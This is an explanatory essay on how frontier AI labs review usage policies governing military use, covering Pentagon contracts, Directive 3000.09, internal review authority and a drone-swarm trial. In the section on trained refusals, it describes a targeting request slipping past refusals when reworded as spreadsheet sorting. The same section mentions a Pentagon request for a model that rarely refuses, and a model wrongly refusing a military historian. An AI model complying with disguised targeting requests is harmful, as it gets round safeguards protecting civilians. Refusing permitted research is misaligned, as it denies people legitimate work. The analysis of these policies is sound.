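# How safety and policy researchers review usage policies at frontier AI labs

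## Usage policies and the rules on military use

A usage policy, or acceptable use policy, is a company's published list of things that people may not do with its AI models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which build some of the most capable ("frontier") models, each have one and also negotiate separate terms with governments. Before a company rewrites its policy or signs such terms, it may ask its own safety and policy researchers for advice, but somebody else usually makes the decision. Outsiders know about this work mainly from company documents, former employees and reporters' unnamed sources, and most of that evidence dates from 2024 to 2026.

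Websites and social networks had acceptable use policies long before AI companies did. Klyman's 2024 paper, *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, compared the policies of 30 AI developers. A developer makes its policy binding by including it in the terms of service that customers accept or in the licence for a downloadable model. Outsiders can see less of how developers enforce these policies. Klyman reports that, of ten leading developers Stanford researchers examined in 2023, all ten published their rules, three disclosed how they enforced them, and two gave users any justification when they enforced them.

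The late-2026 version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* binds anyone who submits inputs to the company's models. This includes people using the Claude app, programmers building on Claude, firms that access Claude through a cloud provider, and those firms' customers. If Anthropic suspects a violation, it may warn the user or slow, limit, or end their access. The obligations fall on users, and Anthropic can change them. Its *Usage policy update* (2025) added a section on hacking because the company's models had become better at acting on their own, and narrowed a blanket ban on campaign and lobbying content after users complained that it blocked ordinary policy research.

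### One request and five limits

A usage policy is one of several limits on what a customer can do with a model. Others are the law, a negotiated contract, the refusals that developers train into the model, and monitoring after release. To see how differently these limits work, suppose an analyst at the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, also called the Department of War since September 2025) gives a model notes on forty buildings and asks it to rank them as airstrike targets.

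**The law** binds the analyst and the commander whatever software they use. It forbids attacks on civilians and permits attacks on military targets, so drawing up a ranked list of targets does not by itself break the law. The legal question arises when someone acts on the list. In NOTUS's June 2026 news report *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official said the human operator and the chain of command are responsible for using any AI tool lawfully.

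The usage policy is much stricter here. Anthropic forbids customers to develop or run software for operating weapons, "including targeting, fire control, or engagement". A separate rule against tracking people without their consent lists battlefield management as an example. On any natural reading, an ordinary customer who asked for the ranking would breach the policy, even if the strike were legal.

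A negotiated contract can change that answer. Anthropic reserves the right to tailor its restrictions to the mission and legal powers of certain government customers, if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate. Depending on its wording, an exception for one such customer might let the analyst ask which of the forty buildings show signs of an attack in preparation, but still forbid asking which to bomb first. A contract for "all lawful uses" would permit both questions. The Pentagon adopted a policy in 2026 that vendors must accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Negotiated contracts are usually private, so, as Klyman points out, the company and its client know which rules apply, while regulators and the public may assume that the published policy does.

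**Trained refusals** act on the model's output and do not depend on anyone signing an agreement. Developers reward a model in training for declining certain requests, and many add classifiers, smaller programs that screen inputs or outputs. Both depend on the text they process, so the model might decline a request containing the words "airstrike targets" but comply if the analyst asks it to sort forty rows of a spreadsheet by fuel storage and distance from the nearest road. It can also wrongly refuse a military historian. Anthropic tells users in its policy that being blocked does not by itself mean they have broken a rule. Developers and customers can also bargain over refusals. Two documents described in The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* indicate that the Pentagon asked OpenAI to minimise how often its model refused military requests. OpenAI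 and the Pentagon both replied that these were drafts, released by mistake, and that the final contract has no such provision.

**Monitoring** happens after the model has been used. Company staff, or software they run, check traffic for signs of forbidden use and then apply the policy's sanctions. This limit is probably the weakest for our analyst, because it works only if the company can see the traffic, and a military customer may run the model on a classified network. After an American airstrike killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the 2026 war, Bloomberg asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the military had used his company's tools in the strike. The Intercept reports that he did not know. A company may also be unable to cut off a military customer. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs agencies to ensure,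 through contract clauses or other means, that no vendor can disable or degrade an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval.

The companies refer to refusal training, classifiers, monitoring and staff review collectively as the safety stack. The ranking request resembles real events. According to The Intercept, The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that US Central Command had used Anthropic's models in the bombing of Iran, including for "target identification".

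### The staff who look after the rules

Companies divide this work differently, but six groups recur:

- Product policy staff write the usage policy and interpret it when a customer or colleague asks whether something is allowed.
- Safeguards staff build and run the detection systems, and at Anthropic the team of that name enforces the policy.
- Lawyers draft the terms and check policies and contracts against the law.
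- The public sector team sells to government customers and serves them afterwards.
- National security staff advise on how defence and intelligence agencies work and what they are likely to want.
- Safety or geopolitics researchers study how models fail and how their use might affect relations between states, and they enter the process mostly as reviewers.

### Dual-use

Nearly everything a general-purpose model does is dual-use, meaning that the same ability can serve civilian and military ends, or harmless and harmful ones. A model that translates a hospital leaflet from Persian into English can also translate an intercepted radio message, which may be used to target a missile. An image-recognition program that counts lorries in satellite photographs can help a retailer study its supply routes, and it can also count the lorries in an army's fuel convoy. Neither military use requires a new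 skill, and often nothing in the input reveals whether the use is civilian or military.

Some military work looks like ordinary office work. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (January 2024) gave writing code and processing procurement orders as examples of tasks that still support an organisation whose purpose is to use force.

A rule against military customers is easy to apply, but it also stops an army doctor from using a model to translate a leaflet. A rule against particular acts, such as using weapons, allows the translation, but someone has to decide how closely an act must be connected to a weapon's use before the rule covers it. Since 2024, the companies have mostly moved from rules about customers towards rules about acts.

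### How the companies' military rules changed

Google set the early standard in June 2018, when it published its AI principles after employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage. The principles listed applications that Google would not pursue, including weapons, other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people, and surveillance that violated international norms.

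Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited activity with a high risk of physical harm and listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as separate examples. The company then rewrote the page and removed the military ban without announcing the removal. The new version prohibited users from harming themselves or others, and listed developing or using weapons as an example of such harm. An OpenAI spokesperson told The Intercept that the company wanted universal principles that were easy to remember. In a later email, the spokesperson added that OpenAI hoped to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

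A reviewer can learn more from the second explanation than from the first, because simplicity did not require dropping two words from a list of examples, whereas the DARPA project would have been hard to reconcile with them. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, told The Intercept that a ban on weapons alone left room to support a military's operations as long as nobody was developing a weapon in the narrow sense. The analyst's request about the forty buildings falls into that gap. The old text plainly prohibited it, along with every other request from the analyst's office, but under the new text it depends on whether ranking targets counts as using a weapon.

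Anthropic took a different route in mid-2024, keeping its general policy but writing contractual exceptions for a small number of government agencies. As Anthropic described them, the exceptions allowed legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, for instance to combat human trafficking, uncover covert influence campaigns, or warn of military activity early enough for diplomats to act. The bans on designing or using weapons, censorship, disinformation and malicious cyber operations still applied to these customers. The exceptions covered only models at AI Safety Level 2, a lower tier in Anthropic's scheme for matching precautions to a model's dangers. The published policy stayed strict, but it no longer described what every customer could do. Anthropic announced the exceptions in general terms and gave examples, which is more than one would expect from Klyman's account of private contracts,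 but outsiders still could not check the wording.

Meta followed in November 2024, opening Llama, its family of downloadable models, to US defence and national security agencies and their contractors. This was an exception to a licence policy that otherwise prohibited military use. A developer has fewer ways to enforce its policy on a downloadable model, because customers can run the model on their own machines and the developer may never see their requests. Klyman considers enforceability a major weakness of these policies, especially for open models, but acknowledges that most users are not bad actors and may follow a clear rule even if nobody enforces it.

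In February 2025, Google removed from its AI principles the list of applications it would not pursue, which included explicit bans on weapons and surveillance. OpenAI had ended its ban on military use about a year earlier.

By the summer of 2025, all the large American developers that wanted military business were free to seek it. In July the Pentagon signed prototype agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The Intercept obtained more than 400 heavily redacted pages of the paperwork through a freedom of information lawsuit. The companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting". They also agreed to advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy, brief it on what future models might do, and join its staff in tabletop exercises. In return, they could receive briefings on military missions and test data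 drawn from military problems. All four agreements listed "autonomous systems" among the areas in which the work might refine the companies' models.

A reviewer who read only the public policies in July 2025 would have learned little about this. Under the agreements, the companies advised the customer as well as supplying it. The agreements also led to further deals for classified networks, and Anthropic and the Pentagon had a dispute over those deals in early 2026.

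### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon has its own rule on autonomous weapons, which officials cite when critics ask what stops the military from handing decisions to a machine. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it as Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The latest public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on January 25, 2023.

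Its central distinction is who selects the target. Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous one engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Both kinds must be designed so that the people who command and operate them can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over any use of force. The glossary defines about twenty terms but does not define "appropriate".

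Each system must pass realistic tests against adversaries who adapt. It must finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or request further input from the operator. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the system's status and switch its functions on and off. Lawyers must review every system for consistency with the law of war.

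Autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials at two points. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the system. Before fielding, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. An approved weapon must go through both reviews again if its algorithms, mission or intended targets change substantially.

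The directive's exemptions are wide. Senior review is not required for semi-autonomous weapons, for operator-supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles by shooting at incoming objects, or for systems that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms or systems that are not weapons.

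The directive also does not ban anything outright. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official in charge of the 2023 revision, told reporters at the time that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system," as quoted by Breaking Defense (2023). In June 2026, a Pentagon official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities, but the directive contains no such requirement. It defines a class of weapons that choose and attack targets without further human input, and sets out how to get one approved. Approved weapons may well remain under human control, in the sense that a person has real power to judge and stop a use of force, but the directive lets the reviewing officials decide how much control to require.

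The directive would probably change nothing for the analyst with the forty buildings. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon covers "prioritizing selected targets", provided an operator decides which targets to engage, and such weapons need no senior review. A chatbot on a desk may not even count as part of a weapon system. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that this approach is out of date and that the whole chain of software leading to a strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. That seems right as a description of where the judgment now happens. If a model puts six buildings at the top of a list and an operator has two minutes to approve them, much of the selecting is done before the operator sees the list.

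The directive is also a department's internal policy, which the department can rewrite. The White House memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline passed in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by the start of December. Horowitz told NOTUS that he was not very worried about the rewrite, because he trusts the military to insist on reliable weapons, but that he would like Congress to put the human role in decisions about force into law. A Senate defence bill drafted in 2026 would partly do this by forbidding the military to plan attacks with AI unless "appropriate levels of human judgment" were part of the process, though, like the directive, it does not define "appropriate".

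## Who reviews a policy and how comments are used

Sarah Shoker joined OpenAI in 2021, led its Geopolitics Team for about three years, worked on two other teams and left in June 2025. She describes herself in *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies* as a researcher "often tapped to provide 'feedback' on military usage policies". She published the essay at the end of February 2026, as OpenAI was closing a deal for the Pentagon's classified networks, and drew only on public reporting. She does not say who asked for her comments, which drafts she saw, who made the decisions, or whether her comments changed any of the wording.

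OpenAI dropped its ban on military use while Shoker worked there. She criticises the vague wording that replaced it and argues that AI companies should tell their employees much more about what the rules allow. A few employees of frontier companies have asked her whether "lawful purposes" is a strong enough limit. She tells them that it depends, and that they have to decide whether they trust their leaders to respond well if something goes wrong. These employees may not have been able to get a good answer at work, but a few conversations aren't enough to tell how common that is.

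### Four degrees of authority

A researcher asked for feedback on a usage policy should find out how much authority that feedback will carry, because it varies widely. There are roughly four levels of authority.

The weakest form of involvement is being informed, which means that someone tells the researcher what the company has decided or is about to decide, and she may ask questions. In late February 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the terms of the classified deal to employees at an all-hands meeting. According to Fortune (2026), he told them that the government would let OpenAI build its own safety stack and would not force the company to override a model's refusal. Employees learned a good deal, but they heard a summary of the terms, which is much less than reviewing a contract.

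Commenting means the researcher sees a draft, or at least a description of one, and can suggest changes. The decision-maker can ignore these suggestions without giving a reason. Shoker appears to have had this kind of role.

To issue a recorded finding, the researcher writes down a conclusion, for example that the company cannot detect targeting requests on a customer's network. The decision-maker must reply in writing before going ahead. The decision-maker can still overrule the researcher, but anyone who later asks what the company knew can read both the conclusion and the reply.

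A researcher whose approval is required can block a policy or a deal. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have said publicly that any safety researcher has this power over a military contract. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, has proposed a standing body to review such decisions.

In The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans says the company "provided feedback" on the disputed contract document, which asked for a model with few refusals. He says OpenAI rejected that language and the Pentagon removed it. If that is right, OpenAI's feedback worked because the company could refuse to sign, which made it much stronger than a comment. A researcher who gives feedback inside the company usually has no comparable leverage, short of resigning.

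Companies have fair reasons to keep researchers in an advisory role. Researchers may know little about military operations or the law of war, they aren't responsible for the company's revenue, and a veto held by a few specialists can be as arbitrary as an executive's decision. But if their comments are purely advisory, a company can truthfully announce that it consulted its safety staff even if every one of them objected. A recorded finding mostly solves this problem without giving anyone a veto, and most reviewers should probably ask for one. A company can also give researchers more authority on some subjects than on others. For instance, it might let them block a deployment whose monitoring doesn't work, but only comment on whether the customer is acceptable.

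### The processes that OpenAI and Anthropic describe

OpenAI (2024) announced a formal process on October 24, 2024, the day the White House issued a memorandum on AI and national security. The company had developed a framework for assessing national security partnerships over the previous months. Its Product Policy and National Security teams lead an evaluation of each potential use, checking it against the usage policies and four values: democratic values, safety, responsibility and accountability. OpenAI's examples of suitable work were cyber defence with DARPA, administrative help for the US Agency for International Development, and bioscience research with Los Alamos National Laboratory.

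Those examples are all easy cases. The four values are too broad to settle many disputed cases by themselves, so decisions depend heavily on the people who apply them. OpenAI said which teams lead the evaluation, but not who makes the final decision, whether a negative evaluation stops a deal, or whether safety researchers take part.

OpenAI's job advertisements give some more detail, although they describe jobs the company hopes to fill and may not match what its staff do. Its *Product Policy* advertisement for a national security specialist says the job includes preparing "decision briefs for internal stakeholders" on sensitive uses. The specialist would also "drive national-security deployments through required safety, risk, and governance processes". A researcher's comment may therefore reach the decision-maker only if the specialist, who is also responsible for getting deployments through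 those processes, includes it in the brief. A reviewer should ask to read the brief before it goes to the decision-maker.

OpenAI's public sector team, OpenAI for Government, also takes part. It has a "significant role" in evaluating high-risk defence and intelligence uses, according to OpenAI's advertisement for a *Human Rights & Responsible Deployment Lead (National Security)*, a job on that team. The person hired would write criteria to reduce "ad hoc or case-by-case judgments", which suggests that staff had been deciding at least some cases that way. They would also bring in outside experts on armed conflict and civilian protection to test models and planned deployments. The team probably knows what military customers want better than anyone else at OpenAI, but it also has the strongest reason to approve their requests.

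OpenAI's clearest description of its division of labour is in a job advertisement for a head of government cyber integration. Research and Safety staff measure what a model can do and reduce its risks. Product Policy, Legal and Global Affairs make the policy, legal and government-affairs judgments, and OpenAI for Government handles delivery. Safety researchers are therefore responsible for evidence about the model, while other teams judge whether a use is acceptable. The new head would chair a regular meeting of these teams, escalate decisions that affect several of them, and force "unresolved tradeoffs into writing before they become blockers". That written record is the closest thing to a recorded finding in what OpenAI has published about its internal process, but it covers only cyber work, and its stated aim is to keep that work moving. OpenAI does not say who would receive the escalated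 decisions.

OpenAI has also been adding people who carry information between these groups. It advertised for a senior technical adviser to connect its National Security Policy staff with the safety, alignment, research, security and legal teams. In November 2026 it appointed Dan Driscoll, a former US Secretary of the Army, partly to help its teams understand what national security institutions need. Knowing more about the customer should help reviewers, provided somebody is equally well placed to explain the risks to civilians.

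Anthropic has published more about how it writes its general policy. *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) explains that the company's Safeguards team, which includes specialists in policy, enforcement, product, data science, threat intelligence and engineering, designs the usage policy. The team considers five kinds of harm (physical, psychological, economic, societal, and harm to individual autonomy) and how likely and widespread misuse would be. Anthropic calls this a lens, not a formal grading system, so two careful people could use it and disagree. Anthropic describes the approach as still evolving and keeps it separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which covers catastrophic risks.

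The team then tests the policy with outside specialists in subjects such as terrorism, radicalisation, child safety and mental health, who say what worries them. The testers give the model difficult prompts on those subjects and check its answers against the policy. Anthropic uses the results to revise the policy, the model's training and the software that detects misuse.

In two of Anthropic's examples, a finding led to a change in the product. During the 2024 US election, the company worked with the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, to find out when Claude might give outdated information. Anthropic then added a banner that sent people with election questions to sources such as TurboVote. In a separate evaluation, before releasing a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, staff concluded that the tool could help people produce and distribute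 spam. The company built new detection methods and a way to switch the tool off for suspicious accounts. Neither example shows a comment changing the wording of a rule.

They do not involve governments either. In a job advertisement for the head of its policy design team, Anthropic lists radicalisation, child safety, user well-being, harmful manipulation and election integrity among the team's subjects. It does not say there, or in its 2025 account, whether the same staff or outside experts review its exceptions for government customers. The testing method might not transfer easily to those exceptions, because testers can invent a teenager's questions about self-harm fairly realistically but would have more trouble guessing what an intelligence agency will type on a classified network.

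### OpenAI's National Security Principles

On July 8, 2026, a little over four months after signing its classified contract, OpenAI published a five-page set of principles for work with military, intelligence and police agencies. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) briefly describes how the company wrote them. It held listening sessions across the company and consulted employees from teams including research, safety, policy and government partnerships. It also brought in David Kris, a former head of the US Justice Department's National Security Division, to help run the process and give independent judgment.

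Kris has two different jobs, because a facilitator tries to draw out other people's views, while an independent adviser gives his own, including on whether the company has listened. One person can do both, but OpenAI has not published Kris's advice or said whether he endorsed the final text.

The document has four principles:

- OpenAI supports government uses of AI that benefit people.
- It gives priority to partners who share its values, meaning mainly the United States and its allies. Being an ally does not settle the question, and OpenAI may narrow or end a partnership that keeps conflicting with the principles.
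- It aims to strengthen democratic institutions and avoid concentrating power, partly by helping courts, auditors and lawmakers understand how agencies use AI.
- AI should support human judgment, and people should remain accountable for the outcome. OpenAI adds that this judgment must be "meaningful in practice, not merely formal", because a person may defer to a system or lack the time to check it.

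OpenAI derives from these a list of uses it will not support. It rules out mass domestic surveillance, which includes retaliating against people for exercising their rights and inferring sensitive traits to disadvantage them. It also rules out systems that, without appropriate human judgment, make or trigger high-stakes decisions about identifiable people, such as whether someone meets the legal standard for arrest. The use of force also requires appropriate human judgment. OpenAI will not support war crimes, other gross violations of human rights, or attempts to evade the law or official oversight.

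The principles do not exclude offensive military operations or targeting. A system that automates much of the targeting process calls for "heightened scrutiny", and reviewers should consider how close it is to the use of force and whether people can effectively manage it. Under this text, whether the analyst can have forty buildings ranked for an airstrike depends on a review.

OpenAI promises "a set process" for these reviews and compares it to common law, in which each decision helps settle the next. It calls the results "recommendations", which implies that someone else decides, but it doesn't name the reviewers or the decision-maker. It commits to sharing the precedents with employees, as far as law and security allow, and to telling them about resulting changes to the principles. For a reviewer, this may be the most useful promise in the document. But lawyers in a common law system can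 read the facts of a case, the judge's reasons and often a dissent. If OpenAI's employees receive only the outcomes, they will struggle to tell whether a new case resembles an old one.

The company has disclosed very little about what the listening sessions achieved. It has not said how many sessions it held, how many people came, whether they saw drafts, what they objected to, or which comments changed the text.

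OpenAI (2026) told Amnesty International in a letter of May 12 that its Pentagon agreement already contained red lines against mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons systems, and high-stakes automated decisions. The main prohibitions in the principles therefore existed before July. The principles added definitions, criteria for choosing partners, the extra scrutiny for targeting, and the promise of precedents.

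The July text also states one limit more narrowly than the letter did. The letter's red line was "no use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems". The July text rules out systems that choose and attack targets on their own, unless people have given an appropriate level of authorisation and set limits on the operation. People need not approve every action the system takes. OpenAI describes the contract's restrictions as consistent with the principles. They may be, since a contract can be stricter than the general policy behind it, but a reviewer applying the two wordings would reach different answers about a weapon that chooses its own targets within limits set by a commander. An outsider cannot tell whether a safety researcher, a lawyer, Kris or the public sector team asked for the July wording, or whether anyone argued against it.

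In August, OpenAI promised $5 million in training, technical support and credits for official bodies that oversee governments, in *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026). It also plans to pilot tools that let those bodies examine the inputs and outputs behind a government decision made with AI. A similar record of OpenAI's own decisions would resolve most of the open questions about how it wrote the principles.

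### The decision to join GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil is the Pentagon's portal for commercial AI tools, open to about three million military and civilian staff. It started in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. OpenAI announced on February 9, 2026 that it would join, after deliberating for months over whether its employees would accept the deployment. Albergotti (2026) gives this account in *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT*, citing unnamed people briefed on the matter. OpenAI did not immediately respond to his request for comment.

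The Pentagon wanted to use the model for "all lawful uses". According to Albergotti, Google and xAI had already agreed and had removed some restrictions from their models. OpenAI also accepted the clause, but offered the same ChatGPT that civilians use, with its standard guardrails, so the model might still refuse lawful requests that the contract permitted. The Intercept found that the consumer version declines to help prioritise targets for drone strikes. Uneasy employees could point to such refusals even though OpenAI had accepted the Pentagon's wording.

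The compromise may be fragile. OpenAI can retrain the model or adjust its filters without reopening the contract, and it has not published any term that obliges it to keep the guardrails as they were. OpenAI's announcement, *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), also seems to differ from Albergotti's report. It describes "a custom version of ChatGPT" with safeguards "supporting all lawful uses". In Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026), a defence official later said that engineers had built it to be separate from the commercial model. These accounts are consistent if the customisation changes where the model runs and who can see the data but not what the model refuses, though only Albergotti's sources say that the refusals stay the same.

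Whether employees will accept a deployment is also a different question from whether it is safe. Executives can answer it by working out who might protest or resign, without discussing the model's error rate. Employees did not all agree, and one person familiar with the deliberations told Albergotti that some wanted the military to have ChatGPT so that xAI's Grok would not gain an advantage. Still, if the report is right, the company spent months on how staff were likely to react. Shoker tells her readers that they are among the "invisible pressures" on military policy, and this case supports her claim.

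OpenAI appears to have moved faster on the more sensitive contract. It signed the classified deal on February 27, and Altman later wrote in an internal memo that the company "shouldn't have rushed" to get it out that Friday (Fortune, 2026). He also announced new wording against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. Judging by documents The Intercept obtained, talks on expanding OpenAI's earlier Pentagon agreement had been under way since at least early February, so the rush may have affected the final terms and the announcement more than the whole negotiation. Even so, outside critics were commenting on a contract OpenAI had already signed, and the wording changed within days.

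ChatGPT went live on the Pentagon's generative AI portal on August 31, cleared for sensitive but unclassified data, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). Joe Larson, who leads OpenAI's government sales, told Nextgov that the integration was "grounded in our national security principles". OpenAI agreed to join about five months before it published those principles, so nobody reviewing the deal in February could have checked it against the final text. Officials from OpenAI and the Pentagon also said they don't want to use the portal's models for combat. A reviewer would want to know whether that intention appears in the contract.

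### A procedure for a review

The procedure below is a synthesis of the cases above and ordinary editorial and engineering practice. No AI company has documented working this way.

Before reading the draft, the reviewer should find out from the sender which of the four degrees of authority she has, who will decide and when, and whether she will hear the result. She also needs the old text, the new text, the reason for the change and a version number. Without a version label, it can be unclear whether a text is final. None of the OpenAI contract papers that the Pentagon released to The Intercept carried a draft label, and a government lawyer first confirmed that the disputed one was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation.

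She should then put different questions to each team.

The **business** review covers what the customer wants to do that the present rule forbids, and who else could supply the model to them. It helps to ask for three real tasks, since a phrase such as "mission support" could mean anything. A reviewer who reads only the lab's own policy can miss another supplier. For example, Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models, Despite Ban* relays a Wired report, based on unnamed sources, that the Pentagon experimented with OpenAI's models through Microsoft while OpenAI still banned military use.

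**Legal reviewers** ask which document applies if the contract and the published policy conflict. They also ask whether "lawful" means the law on the day of signing or the law as it changes, what the company can do after a breach, and how it would find out about one.

A reviewer can ask the policy team which earlier decisions resemble this one and what reasons the company gave for them. The reviewer can also ask how the team would apply the draft to one case it clearly allows, one it clearly forbids, and one in dispute. Finally, the reviewer can ask to read the decision brief before it goes to the decision-maker.

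Researchers address how often the model gets the task wrong under realistic conditions, which parts of the safety stack would still work on the customer's network, and who could see the traffic. If nobody has tested this, they should say so, because a decision-maker may otherwise take silence as reassurance.

A useful comment identifies a clause, gives a case that the clause handles badly, and proposes different words. For example, a reviewer might write, "Clause 4 would let an analyst rank forty buildings for an airstrike, and I would add 'but not recommending targets.'" The policy's writers would have to answer that comment, whereas they could easily ignore "This is too permissive."

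When people disagree, the record should show whether they disagree about the facts or about what is tolerable. If a researcher and a public sector manager disagree about how often a model misidentifies a building, they can run a test. If they agree on the error rate but disagree about whether it is tolerable, a test won't help and a named person has to decide. Each side should write its own position, because a summary such as "some concerns were raised" protects only the person who overruled those concerns.

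The decision-maker then answers every substantive comment in a shared log. The invented entries below concern a draft exception that would let a military customer analyse intelligence.

| Comment | Decision | Reason | Change to the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research: "analysis of sites" would cover ranking buildings for an airstrike. | Accepted by the head of policy | The customer confirmed that it does not need rankings. | Adds "but not ranking or recommending targets" |
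| Policy: the customer should report every misuse in full. | Accepted in part by the general counsel | The customer cannot share classified details. | Customer reports within 30 days that a misuse occurred, without details |
| Research: do not deploy until company staff can see the traffic. | Rejected by the chief executive | The customer's own audit logs are enough for this use. The researcher still disagrees. | None. Both sides review the logs after six months. |

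The third entry matters most because it lets the researcher's colleagues see that she objected, who overruled her and why, and when the company will look at the question again. Everyone who commented should receive the log before the company signs or publishes, with a day or so to correct any misstatement of their views.

Lawyers may dislike the log because an opponent in court could obtain it, and some employees will write less frankly if they expect colleagues to read their comments. Short entries help with both problems. When a decision involves classified work, many reviewers cannot see the facts. A reviewer with a security clearance can keep the full entry, and everyone else can at least learn that the decision exists and who made it.

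Reviewers sometimes have only a day. They can use it to write one paragraph on the worst plausible use the draft permits, the evidence for it, and the wording that would prevent it. They can then ask the decision-maker for a one-sentence written reply before anyone signs.

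## Testing the wording of a rule against dual-use cases

Before proposing new words for a clause, a reviewer needs to know what the existing words allow. Rereading the clause is a poor way to find out, because people who know why a rule exists tend to read its purpose into it. Trying it on cases works better. Social scientists who classify documents have a routine that adapts easily to usage policies, although no AI company appears to have published its own version:

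1. List the words that could change the answer. They are often a verb such as "develop", a noun such as "weapon", or a qualifier such as "intentionally".
2. For each word, write a pair of cases that differ in one respect, so that one falls just inside the word and the other just outside. For "weapon", the pair might be software that sets the fuse on an artillery shell and software that schedules the lorry delivering the shells.
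3. Give the cases to two people who did not draft the rule, ideally a safety researcher and someone from the public sector team. Each marks every case as allowed, forbidden or unclear without consulting the other.
4. Where they disagree, ask which word decided it for each of them. Rewrite that word and repeat the test, adding some new cases.

The overall rate of agreement can mislead because readers can agree by chance. Two readers who each mark 80% of the cases as forbidden and the rest as allowed will agree on about 68% of them even if they mark at random (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). The individual disagreements are more useful than the rate, and most of them come from dual-use cases.

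### The drone-swarm trial

In January 2026 the Pentagon opened a $100 million contest for software that would let a commander direct a whole fleet of unmanned vehicles by voice, text or touch. The Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) calls this software an orchestrator. According to Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026), the Pentagon wanted any service member to be able to give orders in plain English, without a trained pilot for each vehicle.

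A month later, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) reported that OpenAI had partnered with two of the companies selected to compete. Two unnamed people told Bloomberg that OpenAI's technology would only translate commanders' spoken orders into digital instructions, and would not be used to operate the swarm, integrate weapons or decide targets. A spokesperson said the company would make sure any use of its tools followed its policies, according to DroneDJ (2026).

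Readers can learn something from that assurance only if they know how the policy applies. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), in force during the trial, prohibited "weapons development, procurement, or use".

Suppose a reviewer considers the model separately from the rest of the system. The model converts speech into structured text, as it might for a farmer steering crop-spraying drones, and doesn't aim or fire anything. That isn't weapons development, so the policy allows it.

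The reviewer could also consider the whole weapon system, including the drones, their munitions, the coordinating software and the operator. The contest had five phases, and the later ones included target acquisition and engagement, according to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*. Michael Dodd, the acting deputy director of the Defense Innovation Unit, said in the unit's announcement that the interface would "directly impact the lethality and effectiveness of these systems". On this reading, a company that supplies the interface is helping to develop a weapon, and every spoken attack order given through the working system uses one, so the policy forbids both.

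Shoker describes both readings and asks what the public should conclude from OpenAI's assurance when it could rest on either. Suchman had anticipated the problem in 2024, when she told The Intercept that it would be disingenuous to contribute to warfighting platforms while claiming no involvement in weapons, because that claim separates the weapon from the command and control system around it.

The whole-system reading seems to fit the words better. Most people would agree that a fuse factory does weapons development, even though a fuse alone is not a weapon. The component reading also assumes that translating an order takes no judgment. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directs the military group that helped launch the contest, wanted commanders to express "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities". If a commander says "clear the ridge by noon and stay away from the village",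 some software has to work out what clearing the ridge involves and where the village ends. OpenAI's model might leave that to other software, or it might do some of it while "translating".

Restricting OpenAI's role may still make the system safer. The Decoder, citing Bloomberg, reports that several defence officials said generative AI should translate commands and not control the drones' behaviour. But that is an argument about risk, and OpenAI's rule bans a category of work even when the risk is low.

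The whole-system reading has its own weakness, which is that it has no obvious stopping point. Four cases show where the readings part:

| Case | Isolated component | Whole weapon system |
|---|---|---|
| The model turns "return to base" into commands for unarmed survey drones. | Allowed | Allowed |
| The model turns "attack the trucks at the bridge" into commands for armed drones. | Allowed | Forbidden |
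| The model translates the armed drones' repair manual into Spanish. | Allowed | Unclear |
| The model chooses which trucks the armed drones attack. | Forbidden | Forbidden |

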